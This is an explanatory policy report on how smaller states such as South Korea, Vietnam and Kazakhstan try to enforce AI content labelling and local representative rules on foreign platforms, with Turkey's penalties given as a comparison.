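# Can smaller states enforce AI content labelling on global platforms?

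## What labelling laws ask for and which states count as smaller

AI labelling laws require companies and people to disclose when they have used artificial intelligence to make or alter an image, a recording or a video. The EU, China and California have such laws, and a growing number of smaller countries have passed their own. The disclosure can be a visible label on or beside the content, or a machine-readable marking in the file, such as a hidden watermark, that software can detect. Most AI-generated content reaches people through a few large platforms, among them Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, which are run by foreign companies in nearly every country. Enforcing a labelling law against a foreign company is harder than passing one, and how much harder depends on whom the law names and how valuable the country's market is to the company.

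### One video, from generator to viewer

Someone could use an AI video tool to make a fake fifteen-second clip of a finance minister announcing a freeze on bank withdrawals, then post it on a large platform where people in the minister's country watch it.

The company that offers the video tool is the provider. A law can require the provider to put a machine-readable marking into every file the tool produces. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required this since 2 August 2026, with four months' grace for systems already on the market. The marking usually has two layers. Signatories to the voluntary code that accompanies the Act combine digitally signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a law firm's summary of the code. The metadata is a record attached to the file, and its signature shows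 whether anyone has tampered with it. The watermark is a pattern in the picture or sound itself that a matching detector can find. More than 190 organisations have signed the code, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from an Australian university's information integrity hub.

Requiring AI providers to mark their output is efficient for a small country, because a few companies run most of the popular tools. But the duty has two gaps. Anyone with a good enough computer can download an open-weight model, one whose files the developer has released to the public, and run it without the marking. The person who made the clip may also live in a third country, in which case the provider has had no dealings with the minister's country.

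That person is the deployer, meaning whoever uses an AI system to make or publish content. The AI Act requires deployers to visibly label deepfakes, which it defines as generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Minor edits do not count, though what counts as minor is contested. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) lists beauty filters, AI captions, extended backgrounds and face swaps among the borderline cases. The larger gap is that the Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of labelling on four platforms, points out that this could exempt a large share of the people who post AI content on social media. A campaign consultant who made the finance minister clip for a client would have to label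 it, but a prankster with a private account would not. A national legislature can drop the exemption, but the state would then have to find the prankster, who may be anonymous or abroad.

The distributing platform is the service on which the clip is posted and seen. A law could ask three fairly different things of it:

- to ask uploaders whether they used AI, and show a visible label if they say yes;
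- to read the marking in each incoming file and add the visible label itself;
- to keep the marking intact in the copy it serves, and keep the label on when other users share the post.

Platforms often fail at the last item, although it sounds like the easiest. When Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded the output of ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, the platforms labelled 61% of the uploads that carried standard provenance signals (machine-readable records of where a file came from), and they commonly stripped those signals afterwards. A viewer who saves a stripped clip and forwards it in a chat app passes on a file with no record of its origin.

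Even the EU does not directly order platforms to do any of this. Its Digital Services Act requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce "systemic risks", and lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way to do so. According to RMIT, the AI Act's rules focus on creating content rather than sharing it. Platforms' own rules partly fill this gap. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found that platforms with conditional disclosure rules typically ask uploaders to declare only AI content that looks realistic. LinkedIn, Pinterest and X have no such rule for uploaders, though all three say they detect and label AI content themselves.

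Viewers have no duty under these laws. They can report a suspicious clip, and the Digital Services Act mentions giving them an easy tool for it, but their reports seem to lead to few moderation decisions. Sekwenz filtered the EU's public database of moderation decisions for synthetic media and found that platforms had acted on their own initiative in 98% of about 153 million entries. Those entries record what platforms chose to report, so they are weak evidence of how much AI content anyone catches, but they do suggest that platforms catch far more of it than viewers do.

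All this pushes a small country towards enforcing its rules against the platform. The maker may be exempt or untraceable, and the provider may never have had a customer there. The platform is the one company in the chain certain to have dealings with the country where the clip causes harm, because it shows the clip to people there.

### Legal reach over a company that is somewhere else

A platform can serve a country without having a presence there. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it files with the US securities regulator, describes a Delaware corporation run from Menlo Park, California. Meta can show a video to someone in Vientiane without having an office, an employee or a bank account in Laos. The video arrives over other companies' networks, and local shops can pay for advertising online. Platforms open offices mainly where there is enough advertising to sell, which leaves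 out much of the world. In a small country, a platform reliably has only its users, some of its advertisers and the telecom operators that carry its traffic.

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of legal power over a foreign service. The first is the power to make rules for conduct abroad that has effects at home, which states use freely. The EU's labelling rules, for example, apply to AI systems and content that reach the EU, wherever the company is based, and any other country can copy that clause. The second is the power to enforce, which mostly stops at the border. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule or agreement permits it. A regulator in a small country can fine Meta, but its officers cannot seize the company's assets in Menlo Park. It would need an American court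 to collect the fine there, and American courts generally decline to enforce other countries' penalties.

A labelling rule can be valid, but enforcing it still depends on what the state can reach within its borders. Some states try to extend that reach by requiring the platform to name a local representative, a person or firm inside the country that answers to the authorities. Others target the platform's money or order telecom operators to cut off the service.

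Even "users in the country" is a less precise category than a statute's wording implies. Meta estimates users' locations from signals such as their IP address and the location they give, and warns investors that someone using a proxy server can appear to be where the server is. A platform that labels videos only for viewers in one country will therefore miss some of them and show labels to some viewers elsewhere.

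### Two measures of size

A smaller state is a country that, acting alone, brings a global platform only a small share of its revenue. The United States, China, India and the EU as a bloc fall outside the term and serve as comparisons. Another way to measure size is by number of users. The choice of measure might matter little for rich countries, but it matters a great deal for many others, most clearly Indonesia.

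The table compares Indonesia with the world on both measures. The Indonesian totals come from We Are Social's *Digital 2026*, an annual survey of internet use. The world count of social media users comes from Kemp (2025), in *Digital 2026 Global Overview Report*, and the world advertising totals come from the same series, as reported by ABC 17 News. The TikTok row uses DataReportal's *TikTok Users, Stats, Data & Trends for 2025* (2025). Each share is the Indonesian figure divided by the world figure.

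| | Indonesia | World | Indonesia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok advertising audience, January 2025 | 108 million | 1.59 billion | 6.8% |
| Social media user identities, late 2025 | 180 million | 5.66 billion | 3.2% |
| All advertising spending, 2025 | $6.97 billion | $1.16 trillion | 0.6% |
| Digital advertising spending, 2025 | $3.64 billion | about $863 billion | 0.4% |

Indonesia's share of the world's social media users is about seven and a half times its share of the world's digital advertising money, which is the main source of income for most of these platforms. If Meta had received every dollar spent on digital advertising in Indonesia in 2025, that money would have made up 1.8% of its revenue that year. At its first-quarter 2026 rate, Meta takes in that sum in about six days.

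The user figures are rough because they come from the audience sizes that platforms quote to advertisers, which include duplicate and fake accounts. For each country, Kemp uses the platform with the largest audience. In Indonesia that is probably TikTok, for which Shopify gives a later 2025 count of 180 million adult users there, compared with 153 million in the United States. The revenue figures are even less certain. *Instagram, the Digital Ad Channel with the Largest Share in Indonesia* (Ridwan, 2026) reports an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower of $143 million in digital advertising for the last quarter of 2025, less than a sixth of what We Are Social's annual total would imply. The two firms are presumably counting different channels. If the lower number is more accurate, Indonesia is smaller by revenue than the table shows.

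The pattern extends beyond Indonesia. In January 2025 TikTok's advertising tools counted 62.3 million people in the Philippines, more than the 57.5 million in all of Western Europe, a UN grouping that includes Germany and France. By October Southeast Asia made up 22.3% of TikTok's advertising audience and 17.3% of Facebook's, according to Branding in Asia's *Internet Users Top 6 Billion, Social Media Becomes a ‘Supermajority’*.

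The two measures differ because of how much a platform earns from each person, which company accounts show varies widely by region. Pinterest made $7.64 per user in the United States and Canada in the third quarter of 2025, $1.31 in Europe and 21 cents everywhere else, according to PPC Land. Snap, which owns Snapchat, earned about $10 per user in North America in the second quarter of 2026 and $1 per user outside North America and Europe (The Next Web, 2026). Meta's accounts for 2025 put 39% of its $201 billion revenue in the United States and Canada and 23% in Europe. Africa, Latin America and the Middle East together brought in 11%, of which any one country accounts for only a part.

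Meta sorts this revenue by the advertiser's address, not the viewer's, so money that a Chinese exporter spends to reach shoppers in Brazil counts as Asia-Pacific revenue. The United States is the only country the table lists separately. Outsiders, including regulators trying to set a fine or guess how much pressure a platform would tolerate, can therefore only estimate what one smaller state is worth to it.

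A country's user numbers still matter to platforms, because most user growth is outside their core markets. Snap's daily users fell by 7% in North America and 2% in Europe in the year to mid-2026, and only the rest of the world grew. Pinterest added more than 20 million users in the third quarter of 2026, 17 million of them outside its core markets (Hutchinson, 2026, *Pinterest reports solid user growth in Q3*). A platform would be reluctant to give up a large, poor country that could bring in more income later, even if the loss would barely affect its income this year.

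A deepfake of a finance minister can do as much harm in Jakarta as in Paris, even if platforms earn less revenue in Indonesia. Indonesians spend almost 22 hours a week on social media and online video, and 64% of them get news from social platforms, the Reuters Institute found.

### Five answers to a national rule

Faced with a rule from one country, a platform can do one of five things.

1. Comply everywhere. The EU's cookie law led websites to show consent pop-ups to people far outside the EU.
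2. Comply in that country only. In August 2020 Facebook, under pressure from the Thai government, hid a group that discussed the monarchy from users in Thailand and left it open to everyone else.
3. Negotiate. Google kept news links in Canada after agreeing with the government in November 2023 to pay publishers C$100 million a year.
4. Ignore the rule. Telegram left messages from Brazil's electoral court unanswered until a Supreme Court judge ordered the app blocked in March 2022.
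5. Withdraw, from the country or from the part of the business the rule touches. Meta took news off Facebook and Instagram in Canada in August 2023 rather than pay under the same law that Google had bargained over.

The Canadian case suggests that these are not fixed types of company. Google and Meta are both large American advertising companies, but they responded differently to the same law, probably because news links matter more to a search engine than to a social feed. A platform's home government can also do the bargaining. The Reuters Institute describes a trade agreement under which Indonesia cannot require US platforms to support domestic news organisations through paid licences, profit-sharing or sharing of user data.

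The choice between complying everywhere and complying in one country depends on whether the law requires visible labels or markings in the file. An app draws a visible label on the screen at the moment of viewing, so a platform can show it in one country and leave it off next door. A tool adds a marking when it makes the file, before anyone knows where people will watch the clip. A provider could mark only the files it makes for users in the country that passed the law, but the finance minister clip would then go unmarked if its maker lived across the border. A smaller state that wants markings to work therefore needs providers to apply them worldwide, which is a lot to demand with 0.4% of the market.

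## The AI labelling laws smaller states have passed

Kazakhstan, South Korea and Vietnam began to apply AI labelling laws in the first three months of 2026. Each law puts the duty on companies that build AI systems or use them in business. None clearly requires platforms to label what their users post, or to keep labels that files already carry. Taiwan places a disclosure duty on platforms, but only for advertisements.

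| Country | Start date | Who must label | Does the duty cover the distributing platform? | Largest fine | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 22 January 2026 | Businesses that develop AI or offer services built on it | Not clearly, except for AI tools the platform itself offers | 30 million won (about $20,400) | The ministry is deferring most investigations and fines until at least January 2027 |
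| Vietnam | 1 March 2026, with detailed rules from 1 May | Providers mark files; deployers label what they publish | Only where the platform is itself a provider or deployer | The AI Law leaves fines to later rules; a cap of 200 million dong (about $7,600) that starts on 22 December 2026 may apply | The AI portal for company filings opened on 28 August |
| Kazakhstan | 18 January 2026 | Owners and operators of AI systems | Not named | Left to other legislation | No prominent case |

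### South Korea's duty on AI businesses

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a general law on the AI industry, and one of its articles covers labelling. According to Cooley, a US law firm, the Act places duties on developers, which develop and provide AI, and service operators, which offer products or services with AI built in. OpenAI is a developer, while a Korean game studio whose characters talk through a language model is a service operator. The Act also applies to AI systems outside Korea if they affect users or markets in the country.

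The Act requires AI developers and service operators to label, but not people who only use AI. *AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?* (문, 2026) reports on a seminar for game companies at which the lawyer Jeong Ho-seon divided everyone the Act covers into four groups: developers, service operators, users and people affected by AI. A studio that makes its artwork with a commercial image generator is only a user of that tool, so it may not have to label pictures that millions of players see. If the same studio lets players chat with an AI character, it becomes a service operator and must disclose that the character is AI.

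The line between using AI and providing it is not always clear. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, gave the example of a bank that screens loan applications with its own AI. The bank could argue that it provides loans and only uses the AI internally (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*, ZDNet Korea). An advertising agency could presumably make the same argument about a synthetic video. But someone who makes a deepfake at home and posts it is a user on any reading.

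A company that does have the duty can use either a sign that people can perceive or a hidden marking that only machines can read, except for deepfakes, where the Act requires a sign people can perceive. 김 (2026), in *EU, AI법 투명성 구체화*, contrasts this choice with the EU's rules, under which a hidden marking cannot replace a label. The Korean ministry's guidelines add that a company using a hidden marking must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the output. 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'*, reported for the Korean newspaper ETNews that critics say this requirement makes hidden marking hard to use in practice.

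The labelling required also depends on where the output ends up. Inside a chatbot or a game, a logo, a pop-up or a note in the interface can be enough, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. The ministry expects clearer labelling on files that people can download and share, which are the ones that reach social media. Companies have found these rules confusing. By late September, 212 of the 461 online queries the ministry's help desk had received about the Act concerned the transparency duties.

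The penalties are light for a large platform. Cooley lists three grounds for a fine of up to 30 million won: failing to tell users that a service uses AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative when the Act requires one, and defying a corrective order or an inspection. Leaving a label off an exported picture is not listed separately, so the ministry could apparently fine a company for it only if the company refused an order to fix it. The maximum fine equals a little over three seconds of Meta's 2025 revenue, which works out at about $6,400 a second.

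The ministry has also postponed most enforcement, holding off on both fact-finding investigations and fines for at least the first year. The International Trade Administration mentions an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations. A sexual deepfake of a real person might qualify, but a misleading advertisement probably would not.

### The gap where Korean platforms sit

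Even when a Korean AI company labels a video properly, viewers may never see the label. The Act binds the company that adds the label, but it does not clearly oblige social networks or streaming services to keep the label in place, as Park Ji-yeon, who heads the technology and media practice at Bae, Kim & Lee, pointed out at a Seoul seminar on 16 November. *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백* (홍, 2026) reports that Park would fix this in a separate law instead of amending the Act.

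In 김's comparison with the EU rules, Jung Won-jun, a researcher at the law firm Lee & Ko, argues that platforms should have to preserve any markings and provenance information a file has when it arrives. This is a fairly modest demand, because platforms would not need to judge whether a video is synthetic. The rule would address the stripping of this information that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on four large platforms, but it would do nothing about files that arrive without a marking.

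The science ministry planned to take its own reform proposals to a public hearing in December 2026. A study group set up in March had worked on them over 49 meetings. The main proposed change is to which companies have duties under the Act. The country's media regulator was also preparing to collect opinions on an AI user-protection law, which might be a better place for a duty on platforms.

Members of the National Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026). One, from the opposition politician Ahn Cheol-soo, would require AI developers to add machine-readable markings and service operators to add labels that users can recognise. Another would exempt simple editing help, such as generating a background or correcting colours. Both would settle arguments among AI businesses, but neither, as 안 describes them,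 would require anything of social platforms.

### What Vietnam's decree requires

Vietnam has more rules than Korea, and they are more detailed. The Digital Technology Industry Law has required identifiable markings on certain AI-generated products since 1 January 2026, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam mandates AI-generated content labels starting in 2026*. The AI Law followed on 1 March. The earlier law's AI provisions still apply alongside it, according to *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners. Decree 142, in force since 1 May, specifies how the AI Law's labelling duties work.

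Vietnam's AI Law gives each party duties according to its role. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam's multi-layered AI development framework* (2026) lists five roles: developers, providers, deployers, users and affected persons. There is no separate role for social platforms. A platform is a provider if it offers an AI video tool and a deployer if its marketing staff publish AI clips, but it seems to be neither when somebody else uploads a clip.

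Providers must put machine-readable markings, such as metadata, digital signatures or digital watermarks, into audio, images and video. Deployers must tell the public about content that could mislead people about whether an event or a person is authentic. They must also clearly label audio, images and video that imitate a real person's appearance or voice or recreate real events. The fake finance minister clip would need a label because it imitates a real person, whatever it shows the minister announcing.

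Decree 142 sets standards for the label but does not seem to prescribe its wording. Vietnam Law Magazine's *Mandatory labels required for AI-generated content* reports that a label must be clear, easy to understand and easy to recognise, and that people must see it before or when they open the content. It must not hide the nature of the content or seriously interfere with watching it. The deployer can place it on the content itself, in a title, caption or description, on the platform's interface or in a spoken announcement. Films and artistic works can carry it in the opening sequence or the end credits.

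This flexibility is convenient for advertisers and film studios, but it allows labels that are easily lost. A label in a caption satisfies the decree when the deployer posts the video, but the caption is lost if a viewer downloads the video and forwards it. The hidden marking may be gone too, if the platform stripped it.

The decree makes four exceptions:

- technical edits that improve quality without changing the nature or context of the content;
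- help with text, such as correcting, summarising or translating it, if the meaning stays the same;
- material that an organisation uses internally and does not publish;
- material from research or testing that the developers do not release.

The exemption for technical edits will probably cause the most argument. It covers cleaning up the sound on a real speech but not cloning the speaker's voice to add a sentence. Using a voice model to restore an inaudible sentence is a less clear case.

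When several parties work on one video, the decree requires whoever creates or edits the content to supply the information needed for the label, and whoever releases it to the public to use that information to label it. If a production company in Ho Chi Minh City makes a synthetic advertisement for a broadcaster in Hanoi, the company must tell the broadcaster how it made the advertisement, and the broadcaster must add the label.

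The arrangement suits businesses that have contracts with each other, but it works less well on social media because the AI Law, like the EU's, does not cover people who use AI privately. They do not appear to have to label AI content or tell the platform how a video was made. The science ministry cannot fix this through guidance, because the decree bars its technical guidance on labels from creating new obligations.

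Since 1 July, Vietnamese news organisations have had to follow a separate rule that requires them to label AI-made or AI-altered text, images, audio and video that could mislead audiences about events or people, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam requires media to label potentially misleading AI-generated content from July* (2026). This rule should be easier to enforce than the general one because these organisations are in Vietnam and the government licenses them.

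### Enforcement in Vietnam so far

Law firms' descriptions of the start date are hard to reconcile. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) states that the labelling duty applied from 1 May with no grace period. Yet the AI Law gives systems that were running before 1 March a grace period of 12 months, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. Both could be true if an advertising agency had to start labelling in May, while a video generator already available in February has until March 2027 to add its hidden markings. In that case, the labels and hidden markings will not work together until then.

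Vietnam's government was not ready either. Companies using the transition period had to file a notice and a compliance plan through a government AI portal within 60 days of 1 May, according to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*. Tilleke & Gibbins reported in *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) that the portal did not exist in early June and that the government had announced no formal alternative. It opened on 28 August, two months after the deadline, according to *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026) in the government's online newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ. The ministry is also supposed to publish the outcome of violations on the portal.

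Fines are the least settled part. The AI Law provides for penalties up to criminal liability but leaves administrative fines to later regulations. In November the government issued Decree 401, which caps fines for breaches in the digital-technology industry at 100 million dong for individuals and 200 million for organisations, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). The fines start on 22 December, according to Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). Decree 401 may cover missing AI markings, because the Digital Technology Industry Law includes a marking duty, but its headline provisions concern other breaches, such as failing to share data with a state database and obstructing lawful production. Either way, its maximum fine is well below even Korea's.

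Five groups representing American companies, including the software lobby BSA and the US Chamber of Commerce, nevertheless objected to Decree 142 in a letter to Vietnam's prime minister on 20 May. In the Vietnamese version, BSA's *Quan ngại của Cộng đồng Doanh nghiệp Hoa Kỳ* (2026), they ask the government to accept hidden watermarks and signed metadata instead of visible labels, which they say are easy to remove and likely to tire viewers. They also ask it to restore a waiver for first offences during the transition.

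Their most consequential request is to make whoever posts the content responsible for the visible label. They argue that providers and deployers cannot monitor every prompt or know where an output will end up. This is a reasonable point about a company that sells a general video tool. For foreign content, though, the change would move the duty from companies that Vietnam might be able to reach to individuals it mostly cannot.

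### Kazakhstan, and rules that are not labelling laws

Kazakhstan's president signed its AI law in November 2025, and it took effect on 18 January 2026, four days before Korea's. It requires synthetic content to carry both a machine-readable marking and a warning that people can perceive, so on paper it is closer to the EU's approach than to Korea's, which accepts either one. The duty falls on those who own or operate AI systems. The law leaves penalties to other legislation, and Kazakhstan's market is far smaller than Korea's or Vietnam's, which gives it less leverage over foreign companies.

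Several measures that resemble AI labelling laws do not legally require AI labels. In July 2026, Nepal's cabinet approved a National Advertising Policy that brings AI-generated advertisements and deepfakes under regulatory oversight and requires influencers to declare sponsored content, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal brings social media, AI advertising under new national policy* (2026). The policy sets out what the government intends to regulate, so a platform that ignored it would not be breaking a statute on AI labels. Thailand has required social media companies to verify advertisers' identities since 1 November 2026. This may help to trace the person behind a deepfake advertisement, but it does not require anyone to disclose the use of AI.

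Denmark and Spain are harder to classify because the EU's AI Act already applies in both, so neither acts alone on labelling. Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to give people a right over their own face and voice, which would let them demand the removal of a deepfake, even a labelled one. Spain's cabinet approved a draft bill in March 2025 to punish, among other things, failure to label AI content as the EU's rules require.

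In May, Vietnam's public security ministry also proposed stricter penalties for using AI and deepfakes to spread falsehoods, according to Việt Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026). The penalties would apply whether or not the video had a label.

### An unlabelled deepfake from abroad

Suppose someone in a third country makes the finance minister clip and posts it without a label on a foreign platform, where people in Seoul, Hanoi and Astana watch it.

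In South Korea the person who posted the clip has broken no labelling rule, because users have no duty to label. Nor, clearly, has the platform. The company behind the video tool has a duty if its service affects users or markets in Korea. If the tool marked the clip and the platform stripped the marking on upload, perhaps nobody has broken the Act, and viewers still see no label. If the tool never marked the clip, its maker has broken the Act, and Korea has a fair chance of enforcing it against a large company. OpenAI and Google both meet the thresholds for naming a representative in the country, according to TRT World's *South Korea enacts comprehensive law to govern safe use of AI models* (2026). If the poster ran an open-weight model at home, there is probably no company for the ministry to pursue. The only case where a platform clearly has a duty is when the clip was made with its own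 AI generator.

In Vietnam, as in the EU, a paid consultant would have to label the clip but a prankster would not. However, the AI Law covers foreigners only if they take part in AI activities in Vietnam, and it is doubtful whether posting a video from another country counts. Even if it does, the law would be hard to enforce against a consultant who is abroad. The tool's maker must mark its output, but only makers of high-risk systems need a contact point in the country, and a general video generator would normally be classed as medium-risk.

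Vietnamese officials could also argue that a platform conceals a label when it strips a provider's marking from a file. The AI Law prohibits concealing or falsifying mandatory labels and disclosures, whatever the system's risk level. A platform would reply that its software discards metadata from every video to compress it, with no intent to hide anything, and this defence might well succeed.

Vietnam can most easily punish a Vietnamese user who shares the clip. Since 1 July, sharing false information on social media has carried a fine of 20 to 30 million dong (roughly $760 to $1,140), according to SGGP's *Vietnam to hike fines for social media violations under new decree*. That offence is unrelated to labelling, and the person fined may have believed the video.

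In Kazakhstan, the owner or operator of the AI system is again responsible for any breach. If a foreign toolmaker has no office or staff there, the state has nothing to act against, and the law does not name the platform as a responsible party.

The result changes if an advertising agency in Hanoi makes the same clip for a client and publishes it itself. The agency is a deployer, the clip imitates a real person, and officials can visit the agency's office. Vietnam's labelling rules therefore burden domestic businesses most, although these are the least likely to publish a fake announcement about Vietnamese banks under their own names.

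## Laws that require a local representative or registration

To gain leverage over platforms based abroad, some states require them to name a local representative. Others require them to register or obtain a licence before serving people in the country.

At a minimum, a local representative gives a state an address where it can deliver orders. Without one, a regulator has to send its order abroad, sometimes through another government, and may wait months to learn whether anyone has read it. Delivering the order to a local representative can start a legal deadline. If the representative is a company with money in a local bank, the state may be able to collect a fine there. If it is a person, or employs people, the police can question or arrest them. Registration adds a legal status that the state can refuse or take away.

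### South Korea's AI representatives

South Korea created its first duty of this kind in September 2018, so that Koreans could complain to foreign internet companies about the handling of their data. Article 36 of the AI Basic Act applies the same idea to AI. It covers foreign AI businesses that have no address or office in Korea and meet any one of three thresholds:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year;
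- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (roughly $7 million) in the previous year;
- an average of at least 1 million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

The first threshold counts the whole company's sales, so a global platform meets it without earning anything in Korea, according to Asia Economy's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. A fourth trigger is a past fine for defying an order from the science ministry, according to *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* (이, 2026), a column by a lawyer at the Korean firm Hwawoo. This trigger has little effect while the ministry is holding back its fines.

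Smaller foreign toolmakers are exempt from Korea's requirement to appoint a local representative. A face-swapping app with 900,000 daily users in Korea and $5 million in sales would not need one, although it might produce more deceptive video than a large company's chatbot. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, argues that stricter oversight of foreign firms should depend on whether a particular system is designated high-risk, rather than on the company's revenue and user numbers. That might suit safety rules for AI in hospitals, but it would work badly for labelling, because an ordinary video generator can make a convincing deepfake without belonging to any high-risk category.

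이나연 (2026) reported in *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐*, for ZDNet Korea, that by 7 August 2026, six months after the law took effect, Anthropic was the only foreign company to have both named a representative and completed its filing. Google had applied and was correcting its paperwork, and OpenAI had not finished. The ministry planned to meet the main foreign AI companies before the end of the year to ask what was delaying them.

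The companies already talked to the ministry regularly about the Act, so a formal filing may not have seemed urgent. Some may have been waiting for the law to change. A bill that Cho In-cheol and other ruling party members introduced in May would require companies to give their Korean subsidiary priority when choosing a representative, report any change of representative and keep a named contact available at all times.

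A ministry official gave another explanation to Son (2026), a reporter for the Korean outlet DigitalToday. The official said companies were working out how much authority the representative should have, and worried more about the effect on their contracts and their position under international law than about the penalty. The penalty is unlikely to have worried them much, because a company that fails to appoint a representative faces a flat fine of 20 million won (about $14,000), which does not rise for repeat offences, and the ministry is deferring the fine.

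A company with a Korean subsidiary could also argue that Article 36 does not apply to it because it has an office in the country. The ministry disagrees. An official told 이나연 that the test is who actually runs the service, so a company may still need a representative if its foreign headquarters runs the service.

The representative has a narrow job. Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, lists three tasks: submitting the results of safety measures for the largest AI systems, asking the ministry whether a system counts as high-impact, and supporting safety measures for high-impact systems. None of these concerns labelling, which the Act covers in a separate article. If the representative breaks the law while doing one of these tasks, the Act treats the breach as the company's own, but it has no such rule for a representative who ignores a letter about a missing label.

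If the ministry learned that a foreign video tool had produced the finance minister clip without a label, it could write to the tool's representative, who would probably pass the letter on. That would save some time, but the order to correct the fault would still be addressed to the company abroad.

### Named but not answering

Korea's privacy law has a longer record, and it shows that a company can appoint a representative without becoming easier to reach. In 2021 Kim Young-sik, a member of parliament, found that the representatives of nine companies, including Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, were corporations registered at one address. According to Kang, in *Youngsik Kim Proposes 'Google Proxy Law'*, the corporate registry listed their purpose as acting as domestic agents. Kim complained that a company of that sort could slip away even after breaking the law.

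South Korea's parliament eventually stopped foreign companies with Korean subsidiaries from naming outside firms as their domestic representatives. Since 2 October 2025, a foreign company that controls a Korean entity has had to name that entity, and its headquarters has had to supervise the work. Control means holding at least 30% of the equity or having power over board appointments, according to MLex's *South Korea's revised privacy decree tightens oversight of foreign service providers* (2025). A week before the rule began, the privacy commission announced that 16 companies with Korean subsidiaries had named law firms or separate companies instead. Asia Economy's *Google, Meta, OpenAI, etc. Required to Designate Korean Subsidiaries as Domestic Representatives* lists them, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft, PayPal, Zoom, Spotify and Shein. AliExpress, Temu, Airbnb, BYD and Oracle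 had already named their subsidiaries.

The companies had six months to switch, and OpenAI changed its Korean privacy policy on 1 April 2026, one day before the deadline. But it left its duty under the AI law unmet for months. Part of the reason is probably that the privacy commission could fine latecomers, while the science ministry had said it would not. The privacy change was also easier, because OpenAI already had a representative under that law and only had to replace it and update a web page, whereas the AI law requires a filing that the ministry can send back.

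The new representative did not always help the people it was meant for. In September 2026 the commission published a follow-up check on companies whose privacy policies it had rated poorly the year before. People who telephoned the representatives of OpenAI and Nike were told to write to an email address, and nobody replied, according to *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신* (전, 2026), an article in the Korean outlet NewsTomato. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, answered Korean users in Chinese. The commission recommended improvements but fined none of them over this. The check did prompt other foreign companies to translate their instructions into Korean and reorganise how their representatives handled complaints.

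The Fair Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, will be the third Korean agency to require a local representative. Large foreign online sellers and platforms must name one by 21 January 2027. Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*, reports that the duty applies to companies with global sales of 1 trillion won or an average of 1 million Korean users a month, and to some smaller firms that have seriously harmed consumers. The commission says it will investigate companies that miss the date, although a three-month adjustment period follows.

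OpenAI will then need a representative under each of three Korean laws, which cover privacy, AI and consumer protection. A viewer who wants to know why a deepfake had no label would have no clear reason to contact any of these representatives.

### Turkey's escalating penalties

Turkey used much heavier penalties, and the large platforms eventually complied. In July 2020 its parliament amended the internet law, Law No. 5651, to require foreign social networks with more than a million daily users in Turkey to appoint a representative. Only VKontakte, a Russian network, had done so by the 2 November deadline. Facebook had told the government that it would not comply, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group.

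The penalties rose in steps. The regulator, BTK, imposed fines of 10 million lira (more than $1 million) on 4 November and further fines of 30 million lira ($3.8 million) in December. The next step was a ban on advertising, followed by bandwidth cuts that would make the service too slow to use. The table gives the date each platform told the regulator it would appoint a representative. The dates come from *Legal framework*, part of a study by İFÖD, a Turkish freedom-of-expression association.

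| Platform | Date it gave way | Days after the deadline | Stage of the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 16 December 2020 | 44 | After the second round of fines |
| TikTok | 8 January 2021 | 67 | After the second round of fines |
| Dailymotion | 9 January 2021 | 68 | After the second round of fines |
| LinkedIn | 16 January 2021 | 75 | Three days before the first advertising bans |
| Facebook and Instagram | 18 January 2021 | 77 | One day before the first advertising bans |
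| Twitter | 19 March 2021 | 137 | Two months into its advertising ban |
| Pinterest | 9 April 2021 | 158 | Nearly three months into its advertising ban |

Global Voices' *Turkey reins in social media* (2021) credits the fines with making platforms comply, but the timing suggests that they mattered less than the advertising ban that came next. The two rounds of fines cost a platform about $5 million at most, which Facebook earned in roughly half an hour in 2020. Facebook ignored the first round and complied just before the advertising ban. YouTube is the strongest evidence that the fines worked, because it complied within days of the second round, but it too could expect the ban.

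The advertising ban was effective because it applied to people inside Turkey. As EFF explained, it prohibited Turkish taxpayers from buying advertisements on the platform or paying it. The state could enforce the ban by auditing Turkish businesses, without having to collect anything from California. Twitter held out longest of the large networks, possibly because it had less advertising to lose in Turkey. It gave in about a month before BTK could have asked a court for the first bandwidth cut.

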